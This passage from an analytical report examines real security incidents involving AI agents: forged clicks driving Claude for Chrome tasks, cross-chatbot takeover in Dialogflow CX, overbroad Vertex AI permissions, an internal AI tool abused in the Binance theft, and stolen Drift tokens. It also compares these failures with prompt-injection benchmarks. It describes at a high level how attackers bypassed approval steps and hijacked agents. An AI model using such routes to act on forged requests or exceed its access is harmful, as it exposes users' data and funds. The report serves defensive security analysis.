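Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company Manifold Security found that another extension could still start these tasks, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person or a program. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the list of tasks changed which requests could be made without changing who could make them.

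By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report, saying that an earlier one already covered the problem and would stay open until there was a complete fix. It later marked that earlier report as resolved. The Hacker News itself examined the July 7 version and found the same weakness, which was still unpatched on July 14.

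Manifold had also reported that the extension could start in a mode that skips all permission checks if its internal address contained a certain setting. Anthropic did not treat this as a vulnerability because only the extension itself could create such an address. That is a reasonable argument for giving the issue low priority, but a later bug could let attackers use the setting to skip the approval step.

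The attack is closer to a confused deputy than to indirect prompt injection, which is Manifold's classification. The attacker only chose from prompts that Anthropic had written, and the extension used the user's authority to act for another program. TechRadar reports that the flaws appeared with Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have carried out the task, because the request looked like the user's own.

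Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups this case with July research on poisoned memory and argues that both have the same underlying flaw. In each, an agent acts for someone it should not trust, but the fixes are different. Checking that clicks are genuine would not stop a stranger's email from changing a colleague's saved address, as in the tests by Torres and colleagues, and recording where each memory came from would not stop a forged click.

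### Edit rights on Google's agent platforms

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for customer service, banking and health care. Developers can add their own code to a chatbot, which Google runs. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, reports that all chatbots with such code in the same customer project shared one environment, where code from one chatbot could replace the software that ran code for the others.

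Anyone with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore read conversations on every other chatbot in the project that used the feature. Without involving the model, they could also make those chatbots send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. The Hacker News (2026) points out that, because the attack required edit permission, the realistic attacker was a malicious employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account, not a stranger on the internet.

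Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. The flaw received no CVE number. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) quotes Google as saying that it had fully mitigated the issue and had "no known indication of customer compromise", and that customers did not need to act.

Varonis also knew of no real attacks, but an attack could have gone unnoticed. Google's customer logs did not record the replaced software, and an attacker could restore the chatbot's original code afterwards so that everything looked normal. Customers could find only indirect traces, such as an unexpected edit. According to Varonis, both companies recommend that customers review past changes for suspicious edits, although Google told Axios that no action was required.

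An earlier flaw in Dialogflow CX also meant that a permission that seemed to cover one chatbot gave much wider access. NIST's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* describes how developers who could edit one agent's webhooks (its connections to outside services) could gain access to resources across the whole project. Google fixed this in February 2025.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found overly broad default permissions in Vertex AI, another Google platform for building agents. The researchers compromised a single service agent, an account the platform uses to do its work, and gained privileged access to data in the customer's project. They also reached restricted source code in a Google-owned project. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. This helps customers who read it and narrow the permissions,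 but others may keep the defaults.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and summarises the exchange's initial report. The operation began in June. The attackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then stole the funds through a third engineer's computer.

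Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours. Binance says about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, but Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) cautions that frozen assets have not necessarily been returned. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the exchange has rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials.

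The attackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that on October 20 the tool helped them reach two more engineers' computers. Radar Digital says they used it to reach the wallet systems. Both accounts could describe the same step, since an engineer's computer can be a route to a wallet system, but Radar Digital's makes the tool seem closer to the money.

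Commentators disagree about what caused the theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding", or having AI write software with little human review. Segal mostly blames familiar methods: a tampered package manager (a program that installs other software), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. But he considers the use of the victim's own AI tool the one new element, and says this is the first large incident in which it appears in the public record.

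Segal's explanation fits the reported sequence better. An engineer who writes all their code by hand can still be tricked into running a stranger's coding test on a work computer. But the AI tool could still have mattered, even though the other steps were familiar. If the computer used for the withdrawals was one of the two that the attackers reached with its help, the tool was part of their route. They had been inside Binance's systems for months and might have found another route, but nobody can know whether they would have done so before being noticed.

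It also matters how the attackers got control of the tool. They may have planted instructions in something it read, which would be indirect prompt injection. Or they may have used it through a compromised employee's account, in which case the tool could have worked as designed. Limiting what the tool could reach would help in both cases, while making it resistant to planted instructions would help only in the first.

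Binance's account is preliminary, and Makhana Mornings notes that it is subject to further investigation and independent review. Binance was also the victim, so it has an interest in how the public understands the theft. The report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

### A chatbot's stolen credentials

In another confirmed case, in August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts without having to interact with a model. A token is a credential that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf. Companies had given Drift tokens so that it could work with their sales records, and the stolen tokens gave the attackers the same access.

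Adversa AI lists a guide that uses this breach to explain how an agent's identity accumulates credentials. Attackers took the companies' data through the connection the companies had set up to a chatbot, though some people would not call this an attack on an agent because the chatbot's answers played no part. For the owner of the bill-paying assistant, a stolen key to the bank connection would be at least as bad as a successful prompt injection.

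### Real causes and tested causes

Most benchmarks of agent security measure whether planted text changes what a model does. That covers only part of what failed in these cases.

| Case | What failed | Would a prompt injection benchmark test it? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and PleaseFix | The agent acted on outside text and had access to private data | Partly |
| Claude for Chrome | The extension accepted a program's click as the user's | No |
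| Dialogflow CX | Chatbots shared an environment, and edit rights allowed control of it | No |
| Vertex AI | Default permissions were too broad | No |
| Binance | Engineers ran malicious software, and a deployment permission was too broad | Only if attackers planted text for the AI tool |
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen tokens gave access to customers' data | No |

Benchmark results differ from deployment risk partly because a benchmark usually runs an agent in one configuration, while users of the same product choose different ones. In Claude for Chrome, the approval setting determined whether the user had a chance to stop a forged task. A score from the default mode would provide little evidence about the risk to people who had turned approvals off.

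Permissions are another cause of failures that benchmarks such as AgentDojo hold fixed. A permission can allow more than its name suggests, as the permission to edit a Dialogflow chatbot did. Benchmark scores can't show this because the simulated tools can do only what the benchmark's builders allowed.

Benchmarks also tend not to test whether an agent can tell who made a request, because the test harness supplies the user's request. In the Claude for Chrome case, the false request arrived through the channel meant for the user, so an instruction hierarchy would not have helped.

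Integration problems appear only when an agent runs alongside other software. In the Claude for Chrome flaw, the agent shared a browser with another extension, and in the Dialogflow flaw, chatbots shared an environment with each other. Benchmarks normally run an agent in a clean environment of its own, where neither flaw could arise. The automated testing described earlier has found many ordinary coding flaws in open-source agents, but it examines only the agents' own code, not other software a customer might install alongside them.

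Finally, a benchmark tests one version at one time, while an organisation is exposed for as long as a known flaw remains unfixed. The Dialogflow flaw remained unfixed for about seven months after it was reported. The one in Claude for Chrome lasted at least 54 days and eight releases. Customers of a cloud service can't install a fix themselves, and Dialogflow customers couldn't inspect the environment that contained the flaw.

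These cases are not a random sample, so the number of "No" entries in the table doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor problem. Security companies publicise flaws that make a striking demonstration. Developers may also treat an ordinary successful injection as a known limitation of language models and publish no advisory, whereas a missing check in code is easier to describe and fix. The cases do show that an agent can fail badly even when the model makes no mistake that a benchmark would record.

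### How much harm goes unrecorded?

The harm so far appears to have been limited. Of more than 15,000 planted instructions on the web, only 13 tried to steal data, and Khodayari and colleagues conclude that such text is not yet a dominant threat. Microsoft reported no known victims of EchoLeak, and Google reported none of the Dialogflow flaw. Criminals also have well-tested methods that don't depend on AI agents. Most of the steps in the Binance theft would have worked against a company with no AI tools.

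But an attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and publishes the result:

recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share traced to an agent × share published

If each share were 30%, a number I made up for illustration, about one case in 37 would become public. The real shares could easily be low. The Dialogflow flaw left almost nothing in the logs. An agent also acts under its user's login, so a stolen file may look like one the user chose to share. Companies may also have little reason to publish what they find.

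Employees may also stay silent. Segal points out that someone who suspects a job interview infected their work computer has to admit to job hunting to report it. He knows of no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the incentive to stay silent exists at any company. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such a mistake.

Under-reporting probably hides some kinds of harm more than others, though it is not evidence that the hidden total is large. People usually notice missing money. If the bill-paying assistant sent 84 euros to a forger, the electricity company would soon ask why the bill was unpaid. But the user might never find out that the assistant had forwarded old invoices to a stranger. Any hidden harm is therefore more likely to be copied data than stolen payments.

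The total publicly known financial loss from attacks on agents also depends heavily on whether one counts the Binance theft, in which the AI tool was only one step. Including it brings the total to billions of dollars. The other losses look small next to ordinary online fraud.

Even an accurate count of past incidents would be a poor forecast of future ones while organisations are connecting more agents to email, files and payments. If the number of such agents doubled and each was still as likely to suffer an attack, incidents would double too. The risk per agent could also rise, because an agent that can make payments is worth more to a criminal than one that only summarises web pages.
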